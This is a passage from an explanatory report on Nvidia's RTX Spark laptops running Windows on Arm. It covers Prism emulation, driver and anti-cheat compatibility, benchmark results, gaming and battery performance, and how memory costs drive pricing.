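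Programs that use several cores are harder to translate. If one core writes a picture to memory and then sets a marker to show that the picture is ready, the other cores on an x86 processor always see the changes in that order. On an Arm processor, they may see the marker first unless the program contains a memory barrier, an instruction that enforces the order. Prism has to add barriers to x86 programs, and each one slows the program down.

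By default, Prism favors speed. If a program doesn't run correctly, the user can open the file's properties and choose stricter settings, which Microsoft describes in a troubleshooting guide. These settings add more memory barriers or confine the program to a single core, where it doesn't need barriers. Some older programs calculate with 80-bit numbers, which Prism normally approximates with 64 bits. Another setting keeps the full 80-bit precision but is slower, a tradeoff that an engineer with an old simulation program might prefer.

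### Why drivers need an Arm version

Ordinary programs run in user mode, where Windows gives each one its own area of memory and keeps it from accessing the hardware directly. Prism works only in user mode. Most drivers run in the kernel, which controls the machine's memory and devices. A translator in the kernel would have to meet the hardware's strict timing, and a mistake could crash the PC. Microsoft does not offer a kernel translator, so developers have to build kernel drivers for Arm.

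Microsoft's *Windows on Arm FAQs* applies the same rule to printer drivers that run in user mode. An x86 setup program cannot install an Arm driver, so the owner of an older device may need a new installer as well as a new driver.

Microsoft's *Windows Arm-based PCs FAQ* gives a longer list of possible trouble than Huang's claim would suggest:

- antivirus programs from other companies
- software for virtual machines
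- utilities for CDs and DVDs
- assistive technology, although the developers of NVDA, a screen reader, have updated it for Arm
- cloud storage apps and tools for typing in other languages, which alter Windows itself
- games with anti-cheat drivers that lack an Arm version

A printer, scanner or audio device works if Windows includes a suitable driver or the manufacturer provides one for Arm. Most printers work. Microsoft said in May that the audio, video and MIDI equipment used with the leading creative programs also ran natively, but a musician with an old or unusual audio interface may want to check that model.

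Microsoft's *ARM-based Surface devices FAQ* also lists programs that won't run because they need a version of OpenGL, a standard for drawing 3D graphics, later than 3.3. This limit may not apply to RTX Spark, because OpenGL support depends largely on the graphics driver, and Microsoft's other recent Arm machines have Qualcomm graphics rather than Nvidia's.

### How many programs work

By August 2026, a public catalog called Works on Windows on Arm contained more than 7,000 verified programs and games, according to Microsoft's *Expanding the Windows on Arm app ecosystem across key workloads* (2026). Digital Citizen's *Windows on Arm Reaches 7,000 Compatible Apps and Games* points out that this is a small part of all Windows software, and that many programs still depend on Prism. Programs missing from the catalog may still work. The total is also a poor measure of how many common programs are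 native, because translated programs can be compatible too.

Windows Latest's *Windows on Arm just did what Windows RT couldn't* (2026) listed MATLAB, a program for technical computing, among programs that are "now Arm native", but in May Microsoft had described it as officially supported through Prism.

The programs that most people use every day generally work well on Arm. Microsoft 365, Chrome, Slack, Spotify, Zoom and WhatsApp all have Arm versions, as do Blender for 3D work, DaVinci Resolve for video, the Affinity design programs and the music program Cubase. Discord and Telegram added Arm versions more recently. Windows Latest tested popular programs earlier in 2026 and reported that they mostly worked, though Devin Arthur, who wrote the article, openly supports Qualcomm's chips.

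Programmers can use native versions of Visual Studio and Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's main programming tools. The AI coding tools Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot also run on Arm. In June, Windows Latest named Android Studio as one important exception for developers who need to emulate an Android phone on the PC to test their apps. Microsoft said in May that CUDA versions of the AI tools PyTorch and llama.cpp were planned for RTX Spark. The llama.cpp version was working by October, when StorageReview used it for its speed tests.

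Much of this software is available for RTX Spark because Qualcomm's Arm machines came first. Snapdragon X laptops went on sale in 2024, and Microsoft originally tuned Prism for their processors. *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra Review* (Barr, 2026) credits Qualcomm with much of the growth in native programs, and *Windows Arm race* (Arthur, 2026) says that Qualcomm and Microsoft laid the foundations for Nvidia.

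Mirchandani (2026), in *NVIDIA’s RTX Spark could be the best thing to happen to Qualcomm*, argued in late October that owners of Snapdragon laptops might be among those who benefit most from Nvidia's entry. This is plausible for ordinary programs, since both companies' chips use the Arm instruction set. Features that rely on CUDA will still need Nvidia hardware.

Apple had an easier task when it moved Macs to its own chips because it controlled both the computers and the operating system. Most developers rebuilt their programs within a year or two. Microsoft has to support chips from several companies and decades of x86 software. Microsoft offers developers workshops, sample code and help from its engineers, and Nvidia has published a porting guide. Nvidia's *Port Your Windows Application to RTX Spark* claims that more than 100 software providers have embraced the platform.

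Developers can also convert a program to Arm in stages. A format called Arm64EC lets them mix Arm and x86 code, so they can start with the slowest parts. This is particularly useful when a program depends on another company's component that has no Arm version.

### What Microsoft changed for RTX Spark

The changes to Windows affect speed more than compatibility. Microsoft retuned Prism for the chip's processor cores, and Windows Latest expects translated programs to run better on RTX Spark than on existing Snapdragon machines. Workload profile scheduling, a new method of assigning work to the cores, covers all 20 of them. Microsoft and Nvidia also adapted the Microsoft Power and Thermal Framework for the chip.

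Windows divides memory into blocks called pages, and the hardware has to look up where each page is. Windows now also offers larger pages in the memory that the processor and graphics share, so programs that use many gigabytes need fewer lookups. Together with the higher limit on graphics memory, this should help with large AI models and 3D scenes.

WhatPSU's *NVIDIA Unveils RTX Spark Platform at Computex 2026* reported that several of the kernel changes had not been available for Snapdragon machines. These changes do not remove the need for Arm drivers.

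### What translation costs in speed

Microsoft acknowledges that translated programs run more slowly than native ones but gives no general figure. The slowdown depends on how much of the work the processor does, because graphics hardware does not run x86 code on any PC and so does not need Prism to translate it.

In a game, the processor prepares each frame and the graphics hardware draws it. The two work at the same time on different frames, so the slower one sets the pace. Suppose that translation makes the processor's share take 50 percent longer:

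| Example | Processor time per frame | Graphics time per frame | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding graphics, native | 6 milliseconds | 10 milliseconds | 100 |
| Demanding graphics, translated | 9 milliseconds | 10 milliseconds | 100 |
| Light graphics, native | 6 milliseconds | 5 milliseconds | 167 |
| Light graphics, translated | 9 milliseconds | 5 milliseconds | 111 |

These numbers are invented, but they show why Nvidia could tell PC Gamer in June that it expected little effect in games limited by the graphics hardware (*Developers are creating Arm game ports, wholly Arm-native versions, and Prism-optimised updates*). The argument is weaker when a player turns on DLSS, because it shortens the graphics time and the processor may become the limit. The extra frames from DLSS make up for some of this, because the processor does not have to prepare them in the usual way.

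Slow loading is a more noticeable problem. Barr tested the Surface Laptop Ultra for more than a week and found that some demanding programs, especially games, took longer to load than on x86 machines, "not just the first time you run them". Windows saves the translated code, but later loads may still be slow because some programs create or unpack code while they run, which Prism may have to translate again. Barr also encountered software bugs but still called the machine Microsoft's best laptop yet.

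### Adobe's rebuild

Photoshop and Premiere already had native Arm versions by May 31, according to Microsoft. Adobe's rebuild of both programs, which Nvidia announced, was meant to make better use of RTX Spark's graphics hardware and so deliver the promised doubling in speed.

In June, Photoshop was further along than Premiere. WhatPSU's report from Computex describes a version of Photoshop that used the graphics hardware to combine an image's layers, so filters and other effects could update live. Adobe was still optimizing Premiere, including its use of the chip's hardware for encoding and decoding video.

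On October 15, Windows Central's *Absolutely everything I learned while testing RTX Spark for a week* named Adobe among the companies that had worked to optimize their programs for the chip. A buyer can count on native versions of Photoshop and Premiere, but Adobe's involvement is not evidence for Nvidia's claim that they run twice as fast.

### Games and anti-cheat software

Microsoft says more than 85 percent of the games in Xbox Game Pass, its subscription service, work on Arm PCs, according to Windows Central's *The Xbox PC app is now rolling out publicly*. RTX Spark supports hundreds of games at launch, according to Schilling's *Spielen auf RTX Spark*.

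A game can run well without being a native Arm program. At Computex, Capcom's *Pragmata* ran through Prism, and WhatPSU noticed no dropped frames. Remedy's *Alan Wake 2* ran there as a native Arm program. Nvidia chose and supervised these demonstrations, so they are weak evidence of how well other games will run.

Online games are harder to run because many use anti-cheat software with a kernel driver, which has more access to the system than ordinary software and can look for cheating programs that may try to hide. Prism can translate the game but not the driver. If the driver doesn't load, the game usually won't start or connect to its servers.

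Microsoft (2024) announced that BattlEye, which supplies anti-cheat software for many games, had released an Arm version of its driver. BattlEye's chief executive said the conversion took a few months, with some help from Microsoft. Epic's Easy Anti-Cheat also supported Arm before RTX Spark arrived.

Nvidia promised to fix the remaining compatibility problems. In June it said it was working with every anti-cheat supplier, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's working with all the anti-cheat vendors to make competive games work*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says RTX Spark chip will support all major anti-cheat and DRM* reported that the plan also covered DRM, the copy protection in many games.

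Progress varies from game to game. 91mobiles' *NVIDIA’s RTX Spark made me believe in ARM gaming* describes an early demonstration, while TweakTown and Gizmodo's *Nvidia's Finally Making Gaming on ARM PCs Viable* report promises that Nvidia made before the launch. The date for Call of Duty comes from Devine's *Call of Duty will be on RTX Spark at some point* (2026).

| Game | Reported status | Source |
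|---|---|---|
| *Fortnite* | Ran in a demonstration in June | 91mobiles |
| *Naraka: Bladepoint*, *War Thunder* | Listed as compatible in May | Microsoft |
| *Valorant* | Did not work in June; its publisher, Riot, has confirmed a version | 91mobiles, Microsoft |
| *League of Legends* | Confirmed by Riot, no date given in May | Microsoft |
| *PUBG: Battlegrounds* | Announced in May without a date | Microsoft |
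| *Battlefield 6*, *EA Sports FC 26* | Anti-cheat support promised for launch | TweakTown |
| *F1 25* | Native anti-cheat support announced in August | NVIDIA |
| *ARC Raiders*, *The Finals* | Support confirmed in August | TweakTown |
| Some Tencent multiplayer games | Anti-cheat support promised | Gizmodo |
| Call of Duty | Due in 2027 | Devine |

Anti-cheat support was still incomplete when the laptops went on sale. The day before, Chiappetta listed "Some Anti-Cheat Incompatibility" among the platform's drawbacks. The most awkward gap for Microsoft is Call of Duty, which it owns. Pavan Davuluri announced the 2027 version at Microsoft's Windows event on October 7, and the game's anti-cheat software will get Arm support with it.

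## How do the laptops perform in processor speed, games and battery life?

Reviewers have praised the RTX Spark laptops' graphics and the combined speed of the processor's 20 cores. They have criticized the speed of individual cores, and they disagree about battery life and noise.

Speed tests of the chip appeared on October 15, but Windows Central said its tester could not yet publish battery and heat results for the Surface Laptop Ultra. Full reviews of that laptop began appearing on October 16.

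Barr, Tom's Hardware and Windows Central tested expensive top models. Barr's Surface had 128GB of memory and all 20 processor cores. The cheapest Surface has the reduced version of the chip, so its graphics could be up to a sixth slower than those in the reviews at the same clock speed.

### Processor speed

Processor tests usually give one score for a single core and another for all the cores together, because some work can't be divided among cores as easily as other work. One core does most of the work when steps have to happen in order, as when running a script on a web page. Compiling a large program or rendering a 3D scene splits easily among many cores.

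Several reviewers called the single-core score a weakness. Chiappetta listed it among the platform's drawbacks but called the multi-core speed strong. Hellard (2026), in *The Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra has all the on-device AI you devs need*, reached the same conclusion about the Surface. Killian (2026), in *HP Omnibook Ultra 16 Review*, found HP's laptop underwhelming in web and office programs, which depend heavily on single-core speed. Apple also did better in the processor tests in Tom's Guide's *I benchmarked Nvidia's RTX Spark*.

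Pre-launch figures give a rough idea of the size of the gaps. In June, Notebookcheck estimated the N1X's speed from GB10 results. In August, TweakTown's *RTX Spark multi-core CPU benchmarks outperform AMD's 'Strix Halo'* reported a leaked Geekbench entry. Digital Citizen's *RTX Spark benchmark gives Nvidia a strong first showing* covered a code-compilation test.

| Test | Single core | All cores |
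|---|---|---|
| GB10 as a stand-in (Notebookcheck) | Almost 30% behind Apple's M5 Max and almost 20% behind the Snapdragon X2 Elite; about level with Intel and AMD | Almost a third behind the M5 Pro and M5 Max; almost level with Intel's Core Ultra 9 290HX Plus |
| Geekbench, 20-core chip (TweakTown) | 2,570 points | 23,126 points; ahead of AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 and Intel's Core Ultra 9 275HX, behind the Snapdragon X2 Elite and Apple's older M4 Pro |
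| Compiling code (Digital Citizen) | Not applicable | About 7% behind the 15-core M5 Pro and 22% behind the 18-core M5 Pro; slightly behind Intel's Core Ultra 9 285HX |

A chip that is 30 percent slower takes about 43 percent longer to do the same work, so a single-core task that takes ten seconds on an M5 Max would take about 14 seconds on RTX Spark.

In July, a prototype Surface scored 540 points on one core and 5,771 on all cores in the rendering test Cinebench 2026, according to TweakTown. Notebookcheck found these scores comparable to those of the Ryzen AI Max+ 395 and Intel's Core Ultra X9 388H.

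The low single-core speed probably comes from the core design. The Cortex-X925 dates from 2024 and runs at up to 4 GHz in the GB10. Apple and Qualcomm design their own cores, and the fastest Snapdragon X2 Elite reaches 5 GHz. This 25 percent higher clock speed alone could account for much of Qualcomm's lead.

Someone who replaces a current Intel or AMD laptop should notice little difference in native programs. They may notice more of a difference in translated programs, because Prism's translation requires extra processing. Someone coming from a recent MacBook Pro is more likely to be disappointed.

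The multi-core score is better because the chip has so many cores. In the Geekbench entry, 20 cores together scored nine times as much as one. The gain was less than 20-fold because half the cores are the smaller Cortex-A725 type, and all of them share the same power allowance and memory. Intel's 285HX, which narrowly beat RTX Spark in the compiling test, is a high-power processor that PC makers often put in larger laptops.

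### Games and the 100-frame claim

Opinions on the graphics vary more. The tester at Tom's Guide wrote that the GPU "just broke my testing charts", while Tom's Hardware concluded that gaming was not one of the platform's strengths. Barr put the M5 Max ahead of the Surface in raw graphics computation as well as processor speed.

These judgments may all be right, because they depend on what RTX Spark is compared with. It has far more graphics hardware than most thin laptops without a separate graphics card, but a large gaming laptop can give its graphics card more power than the whole RTX Spark chip gets. Raw computing speed is also only a rough guide to game performance, which depends on drivers, memory and the processor as well.

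Nvidia promised big-budget games at 1440p and over 100 frames per second with DLSS. The result depends greatly on which DLSS functions the player turns on:

- **Native resolution.** The graphics hardware calculates every pixel of every frame. At 1440p, that is about 3.7 million pixels per frame.
- **Upscaling.** The hardware draws a smaller picture and AI enlarges it. In the "quality" setting the smaller picture has about 1.6 million pixels, or 44 percent of the full number. The frame rate rises, and the game responds faster too. The gain is smaller than the saving in pixels, because the processor's work stays the same and the enlargement takes time.
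- **Frame generation.** AI inserts extra frames between the ones the hardware has drawn. Motion looks smoother, but the inserted frames do not respond to the player's mouse or controller. The software also has to hold back a finished frame while it calculates the ones before it, which adds a short delay.

The same 100 frames per second can therefore represent very different amounts of work:

| Setting at 1440p | Frames shown per second | Frames drawn per second | Pixels drawn per second |
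|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 100 | 100 | 369 million |
| Upscaling (quality) | 100 | 100 | 164 million |
| Upscaling and one extra frame for each drawn frame | 100 | 50 | 82 million |
| Upscaling and three extra frames for each drawn frame | 100 | 25 | 41 million |

In the last row, the hardware draws only a ninth of the pixels it would at native resolution. The picture may look fluid, but the game responds to the player as it would at 25 frames per second, which feels slow in a shooting game.

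Memory bandwidth is one reason to doubt that the chip can reach 100 frames per second at native resolution in demanding games. At that rate, RTX Spark can move at most 3GB per frame, and the CPU uses some of that. A desktop RTX 5070 can move 6.7GB per frame and has a larger cache and a much higher power limit.

A laptop graphics card is a fairer comparison. Tom's Hardware's *Mystery reviewer finds Nvidia RTX Spark prototype laptop* described the graphics as "purportedly equivalent" to a laptop RTX 5070. That card has 4,608 CUDA cores, fewer than RTX Spark, but somewhat more bandwidth, and it usually comes with 8GB of memory. RTX Spark's large shared memory should help in some recent games, which need more than 8GB at high settings.

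Nvidia's claim is believable for many games if it includes frames added by frame generation. It is doubtful for demanding games at native resolution, and Tom's Hardware's lukewarm verdict supports that doubt. Lighter games may reach 100 frames per second without frame generation if Prism does not slow the processor's work too much.

### Rendering and video editing

The chip is better suited to creative work than to games. A 3D program can take minutes to render a single image, so the delay from frame generation isn't a problem, and the program can use CUDA and the ray-tracing cores directly. A machine with 128GB of memory can also hold the 90GB scenes that Nvidia promised, which are far too large for a laptop graphics card's own memory.

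*I wanted to love the Surface Laptop Ultra* (Hanson, 2026) rated the Surface's graphics performance very good but recommended the laptop only to creative professionals who need a lot of graphics power and use many local AI tools. TechRadar's *I've been testing Nvidia's RTX Spark chip* was more positive, calling the platform a great all-around package for gaming, creating and coding on the move.

Microsoft's own comparison with Apple needs more caution. Microsoft's *Surface Laptop Ultra* advertises up to 5.1 times the frame rate of a MacBook Pro with an M5 Pro in 3D previews in Unreal Engine 5, a program for making games and films. The figure counts frames from DLSS frame generation, which Apple's chips cannot run. If the software inserted three frames for every frame drawn, the chip itself would account for much less of the lead:

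5.1 ÷ 4 frames shown per frame drawn ≈ 1.3 times the frame rate

With one inserted frame, the same calculation gives about 2.6 times. Upscaling may account for part of what remains. A smoother preview helps an artist move a camera through a scene, but it does not shorten the final rendering by the same factor. The M5 Pro is also the middle chip in Apple's range, below the M5 Max, which Barr found faster than the Surface.

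Video editing uses several parts of the chip. Dedicated circuits decode and encode the video, the GPU applies color corrections and effects, and the processor runs the rest of the program. A simple export may depend mostly on the video circuits, while a project full of effects depends on the GPU. Microsoft says Adobe's work on the chip speeds up two AI tools in particular, Photoshop's Remove Tool, which erases objects from a photo, and Premiere's Object Mask, which isolates them in a video. A faster Object Mask can save an editor a lot of time without speeding up the final export.

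### Battery life

Nvidia promised "all-day battery life" and about the same performance on battery as when plugged in. The second promise has held up well. In Tom's Guide's *I didn’t believe an Nvidia RTX Spark laptop would have the same*, published a week before the launch, a sceptical tester compared performance on battery and plugged in and was "swiftly proven wrong". Barr also listed strong performance on battery among the Surface's advantages.

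Powerful laptops with a separate graphics card often slow down on battery because the processor and card together can need more power than the battery can deliver. RTX Spark uses 45 to 80 watts, which a laptop battery can supply.

Reviewers are less impressed with the battery life. Freedman (2026), in *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra review*, and others found it disappointing, though Barr did not.

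| Reviewer | Machine | Verdict on battery life |
|---|---|---|
| Barr | Surface Laptop Ultra | Enough for a work day |
| Chiappetta | RTX Spark laptop platform | Decent |
| Killian | HP OmniBook Ultra 16 | Mediocre |
| Freedman | Surface Laptop Ultra | "Could be better" |
| Hellard | Surface Laptop Ultra | Mediocre, disappointing |
| Hanson | Surface Laptop Ultra | "Drastically shorter" than a MacBook Pro's |

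Barr and Hanson disagree less than they seem to, because they used different standards. Barr judged whether the laptop could get through a day's work, while Hanson compared it with a MacBook Pro. A laptop that lasts eight or nine hours could meet Barr's standard but not Hanson's. Hanson also wrote in late November, just after Apple released a new MacBook Pro.

The type of work matters even more. Battery life is the battery's capacity divided by the average power that the whole laptop uses. The example below assumes a battery of 90 watt-hours, and its power figures are invented to show the range:

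| Work | Average power | Battery life |
|---|---|---|
| Video on a dim screen | 6 watts | 15 hours |
| Email and documents | 10 watts | 9 hours |
| Documents with some photo editing | 20 watts | 4.5 hours |
| A demanding game or a busy local AI model | 90 watts | 1 hour |

Nvidia's two promises therefore cannot both hold during heavy work, because a laptop that keeps its full speed on battery also draws full power. Anyone who wants to run an agent for hours on a large local model will need a charger.

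Microsoft's own test result is close to the one in the top row. Microsoft played a 1080p video until the battery was empty, with the screen fairly dim at 150 nits. Video playback leaves most of the chip idle because dedicated circuits do the decoding. Freedman and Barr both praised the Surface's very bright screen, but an owner who turns the brightness up will get less battery life than Microsoft did. Microsoft also used a pre-release machine with 64GB of memory, half as much as Barr's.

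### Heat and noise

Freedman complained of "lots of fan noise" from the Surface, while Killian praised the HP for running cool and quiet. Both laptops use the N1X, so the difference probably comes from the laptops themselves. A PC maker decides how much power the chip may use, how large the fans are and how soon they speed up. Sohail's figure of 110 watts for the Surface, if correct, would help explain the noise, because the fans have to remove nearly all that power as heat.

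So a quiet laptop may be a slower one. Owners can often choose between speed and quiet in the settings. Łysoń, for example, tested the Asus ProArt P16 in its fastest mode, which was also its noisiest. Speed and noise results describe the same experience only if they come from the same power mode.

The cooling also adds weight. According to Barr, the Surface is 18 millimeters thick and weighs 4.5 pounds, nearly a pound more than several versions of the 14-inch MacBook Pro and slightly less than the 16-inch one. Freedman considered the weight "the price of cooling" a chip built to run AI models, but Killian listed the HP's light weight as an advantage.

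### Where reviewers agree and disagree

Nearly all the reviews compare the laptops with Apple's. Four weeks after the launch, Hardawar (2026), in *Surface Laptop Ultra review*, called the laptop the most powerful Surface yet but placed it behind Apple. Bowden (2026), in *I've lived with Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra*, was more positive and considered it very close to the best alternative to a MacBook Pro. Tom's Guide's *I’ve been living with Nvidia’s RTX Spark for a week* rejected the label "MacBook Pro killer" and called the platform "much weirder and wildly powerful".

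Reviewers largely agree that the chip is strong in local AI and that Apple's processor cores are faster. They disagree mostly about how many people would benefit from the chip. Barr was not yet convinced by AI agents but still thought the Surface might be his favorite laptop of the year. Freedman saw nothing new in it for ordinary Windows users who do not run AI models, and Killian found the HP's price hard to justify for anything but local AI.

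## What do the machines cost, and why?

The cheapest RTX Spark laptops cost $2,600 in the United States, and Microsoft charges about $5,900 for a Surface Laptop Ultra with 128GB of memory. Memory accounts for most of the difference.

### The machines on sale

Most prices below come from TechSpot's *Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra starts at $2,600, running Nvidia's RTX Spark chip* (2026), published the day preorders opened. The full chip is the N1X with 20 processor cores, and the reduced chip has 18.

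| Machine | Memory | Chip version | US starting price | Available from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra | 24 to 128GB | Reduced or full | $2,599.99 | October 16 |
| Asus ProArt P14 | Not stated | Reduced in the cheapest model | $2,599.99 | October 16 |
| Lenovo Yoga Pro 9n | Up to 128GB | Full | About $3,000 | October 16 |
| HP OmniBook Ultra 16 | Not stated | Not stated | $3,200 | October 16 |
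| MSI Prestige N16 Flip AI+ | Not stated | Not stated | $3,300 | October 16 |
| Asus ProArt P16 | Up to 128GB | Full in the 128GB model | $3,400 | October 16 |
| Dell XPS 16 Creator Edition | Not stated | Not stated | $3,800 | October 16 |
| Microsoft Surface RTX Spark Dev Box (desktop) | 128GB | Full | $5,999.99 | November, US only |

According to Timm's *Preisübersicht*, most makers started with the full chip, which helps explain why so few laptops cost less than $3,000. The cheapest Surface with the full chip costs $3,699.99, more than the starting prices of the Lenovo, HP, MSI and Asus P16. Lenovo may therefore offer the cheapest machine with the full chip, though its $3,000 model probably has much less than 128GB of memory.

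Several other machines had no US price at the October launch. In September, Lenovo showed a second laptop, the Yoga 9n 2-in-1, with the full chip and 64GB. HP announced the smaller OmniBook X 14 in June and was planning a compact desktop, according to Microsoft's *Computex 2026 empowering a billion users with Windows across the ecosystem* (2026). Asus and MSI make the small desktops that StorageReview tested, the ProArt GR1X and the EdgeMesa N. Acer presented a mini desktop with the full chip and 128GB, but TechSpot reported in September that its price and release date were still open. Nvidia said in June that Gigabyte would follow.

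### The starting price

The lowest price at launch was $2,599.99. Microsoft's store lists the Surface at that price, and GamesRadar+'s *The cheapest Nvidia RTX Spark gaming laptops are $2,599.99* lists the ProArt P14 at the same price at Best Buy. Nvidia has reportedly given a starting price of $2,399, but none of the six makers' launch prices is that low. The figure may refer to a discount or a later model.

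One price forecast before the launch was too low and another was too high. In June, a forecast attributed to the bank Morgan Stanley put the laptops at $1,799 to $2,899. The cheapest one costs about 45 percent more than the bottom of that range, and the 128GB Surface costs twice as much as the top. Tom's Guide's *I just tested Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra* gave a rumored range of $3,000 to $7,000 for the Surface alone, which was too high at both ends.

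### What each gigabyte costs

Microsoft offers more configurations than any other maker, so the Surface price list shows how much each part adds to the cost. The German list is the most useful because several neighboring models differ in only one respect. Timm gives the prices of the three models with the reduced chip. Microsoft charges €4,239 for the model with the full chip and 32GB of memory, and Rißka's *Microsoft × Nvidia* gives the price of the 128GB model.

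| Chip | Memory | Storage | Price in Germany | Added cost | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced | 24GB | 512GB | €2,899 | | |
| Reduced | 24GB | 1TB | €3,399 | €500 | Storage |
| Reduced | 32GB | 1TB | €3,759 | €360 | 8GB of memory |
| Full | 32GB | 1TB | €4,239 | €480 | Chip |
| Full | 128GB | 1TB | €6,879 | €2,640 | 96GB of memory |

The last step gives the clearest price for memory, because nothing else changes. Windows Central's *I looked at every Surface Laptop Ultra configuration* lists the same two models in the United States at $3,699.99 and $5,899.99:

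($5,899.99 − $3,699.99) ÷ 96GB ≈ $23 per gigabyte

In Germany, memory costs buyers €27.50 per gigabyte, or about €23 without the 19 percent sales tax included in German prices. At the US rate, memory makes up about $2,900 of the top model's price, or half of it. These prices include Microsoft's profit, so they are a poor guide to what Microsoft pays its suppliers.

Going from 24GB to 32GB looks much worse, at €45 per gigabyte. Part of that probably pays for Windows 11 Pro, because Microsoft puts the cheaper Home edition on the 24GB model and Pro on all the others.

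Extra storage is also expensive. A buyer pays €500 for another 512GB, although the larger drive is faster too. The drive is removable, so an owner can replace it later with one from another company. Microsoft does not offer replaceable memory, so a buyer has to decide at purchase how large an AI model the laptop should be able to run. Enough memory for gpt-oss-120b, which does not quite fit in 64GB, adds $2,200 to the price of the 32GB machine with the full chip.

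### The memory shortage

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's computer memory. AI data centers now buy so much of it that PC makers can't get enough at the old prices. The chips that train and run large models need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips and takes far more silicon per gigabyte than laptop memory. Making more of it leaves factories with less capacity for ordinary memory, and new factories take years to build.

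RTX Spark is particularly exposed to memory price increases because it uses LPDDR5X. Nvidia also uses hundreds of gigabytes of this memory with each of its Grace server processors, so its data center business helps raise the price of RTX Spark PCs.

The amount of memory affects the cost even more than the type. If memory prices rise by $10 per gigabyte, a laptop with 8GB costs $80 more to build, and one with 128GB costs $1,280 more. The current rise in memory prices is therefore especially bad for a chip whose main attraction is a large pool of memory.

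Cheaper laptops face the same pressure. Windows Central's *Microsoft forced to bring back Surface Laptop with 8GB RAM* (2026) reports that the business version of the 13-inch Surface Laptop cost $1,099 in 2025, while its successor with 16GB starts at $1,499. The successor also has a different processor, so memory may not explain the whole increase. To offer a lower price, Microsoft added a version with 8GB for $1,299.99. That is about $200 less for 8GB less memory, or $25 per gigabyte, which is close to the rate for the Surface Laptop Ultra.

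But prices don't depend only on the shortage. Apple sells the MacBook Neo, also with 8GB, for $599, less than half of what Microsoft charges.

### The chip and the design

PC makers do not publish what they pay Nvidia for the N1X. It is unlikely to be cheap, because it uses two 3-nanometer dies and advanced packaging. The €480 price difference between the two versions is a poor guide to the chip's cost. If the reduced chip is the same silicon with some parts switched off, both versions cost Nvidia about the same to make, and the difference reflects what buyers will pay for the extra cores.

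The rest of the laptop is expensive too. The Surface has an aluminum case and a mini-LED touchscreen that reaches a very bright 2,000 nits with HDR video. The Asus ProArt P16 has a 4K OLED screen in a case 12.9 millimeters thick, according to Wccftech's *Hands On With NVIDIA’s First RTX Spark Laptops & PCs*. Notebookcheck lists tandem OLED screens, which use two light-emitting layers, for the Dell and the MSI. None of the six makers launched a basic laptop with the chip, so buyers who want only the memory and CUDA also have to pay for a professional-grade screen.

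### Compared with other laptops

The closest match is another Microsoft laptop, which Staples lists as *Microsoft Surface 8th Edition 15" Touchscreen Laptop*. It has an Intel processor, Intel's built-in graphics and a screen of the same size and resolution. Dell also sells the XPS 16 with a separate Nvidia graphics chip, which provides a second comparison. Geekspin's *Dell cuts $900 off its XPS 16 laptop* reported that version's price in June.

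| Laptop with 32GB | Graphics | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Surface Laptop Ultra, 1TB | RTX Spark, full chip | $3,699.99 |
| 15-inch Surface Laptop, 1TB | Built into the Intel processor | $3,749.99 |
| Dell XPS 16 | Separate GeForce RTX 5060 | $3,450, or $2,550 on sale |

The Surface Laptop Ultra, which uses RTX Spark, costs $50 less than the Surface with Intel's processor, although it has far more powerful graphics. The gap widens with more memory. Staples lists the Intel model with 64GB at $5,299.99, so the additional 32GB costs about $48 per gigabyte, twice the rate for the Ultra. The Ultra with 128GB costs only $600 more than this Intel model. The Intel model may cost less at other retailers, but Staples' markup would have to be large to reverse this result.

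The Dell comparison is less favorable to RTX Spark. The RTX Spark version of the XPS 16 starts $350 above the regular price of the RTX 5060 version and $1,250 above its sale price, so a good discount on an ordinary laptop can matter more than the choice of chip. The processor in the RTX 5060 version can also use all 32GB of the laptop's memory, because the RTX 5060 has its own.

Gamers can also get more for their money elsewhere. GamesRadar+ puts the average price of a gaming laptop with an RTX 5070 Ti at about $2,600, the same as the cheapest RTX Spark laptops. Those RTX Spark laptops have the reduced chip, and Nvidia compared even the full chip only with the RTX 5070, which is a step below the 5070 Ti. In return, RTX Spark buyers get a much thinner machine that can give its graphics more memory.

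TechSpot called the Surface expensive even next to Apple's MacBook Pro, and Barr called its $5,900 maximum price "Apple-like". Hanson wrote in November that the Surface cost more than some of its competitors. Apple's prices also rise steeply with memory, so these judgments are only a rough guide to relative value. A 128GB Surface can look reasonably priced beside one MacBook Pro even if a 24GB Surface looks expensive beside another.

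Laptops with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 also use LPDDR5X, so the memory shortage raises their cost in much the same way. Any large price difference between them and RTX Spark laptops with the same amount of memory would have to come from the chip, the design or the maker's profit.

### Demand and supply

Asus gave the strongest statement about demand. Hunt (2026), in *ASUS laptops with NVIDIA RTX Spark chips are in high demand*, reported in August that Asus could not make enough of its ProArt laptops and that the market's response had "far exceeded our expectations". This demand came from retailers, who were ordering two months before the public knew the prices. Asus also had a reason to describe demand as high, since it was selling the laptops. The shortage could mean that many people want one, but it could just as easily mean that Asus planned for few machines or could not get enough chips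 or memory.

After the prices became public, Hunt (2026), in *Is the Surface Laptop Ultra too expensive?*, found that Windows enthusiasts reacted largely positively, with some detractors. One comment was "Really not bad at all". People who had seen rumors of prices from $3,000 to $7,000 may well have been relieved. However, enthusiasts who discuss a laptop online are not typical buyers, and they may approve of its price without buying it.

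Supply was uneven at first. On October 8, Timm found that Microsoft, MSI and Asus were taking orders in their own German shops, while the HP and Lenovo models were available only from other sellers. Dell had not yet given a German price. MSI's laptop ranged from €3,449 to €7,999, over €1,000 more than the 128GB Surface. This evidence doesn't include sales figures, so it can't show whether the high prices have kept buyers away.

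### Cheaper versions

The leaked N1 would presumably cost less than the reduced N1X, but Nvidia has not announced a price or a date for it.

A smaller chip alone may not make the laptops cheap. Microsoft's German buyers save only €480 by choosing the reduced N1X, and cutting the memory from 24GB to 16GB would save about $180 at the US rate. That would bring the cheapest Surface to about $2,400, still $600 above the June forecast's low end of $1,799. To get close to that price, a maker would probably also need a much cheaper chip and a plainer screen and case, or a fall in memory prices.

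## What is the Surface RTX Spark Dev Box for?

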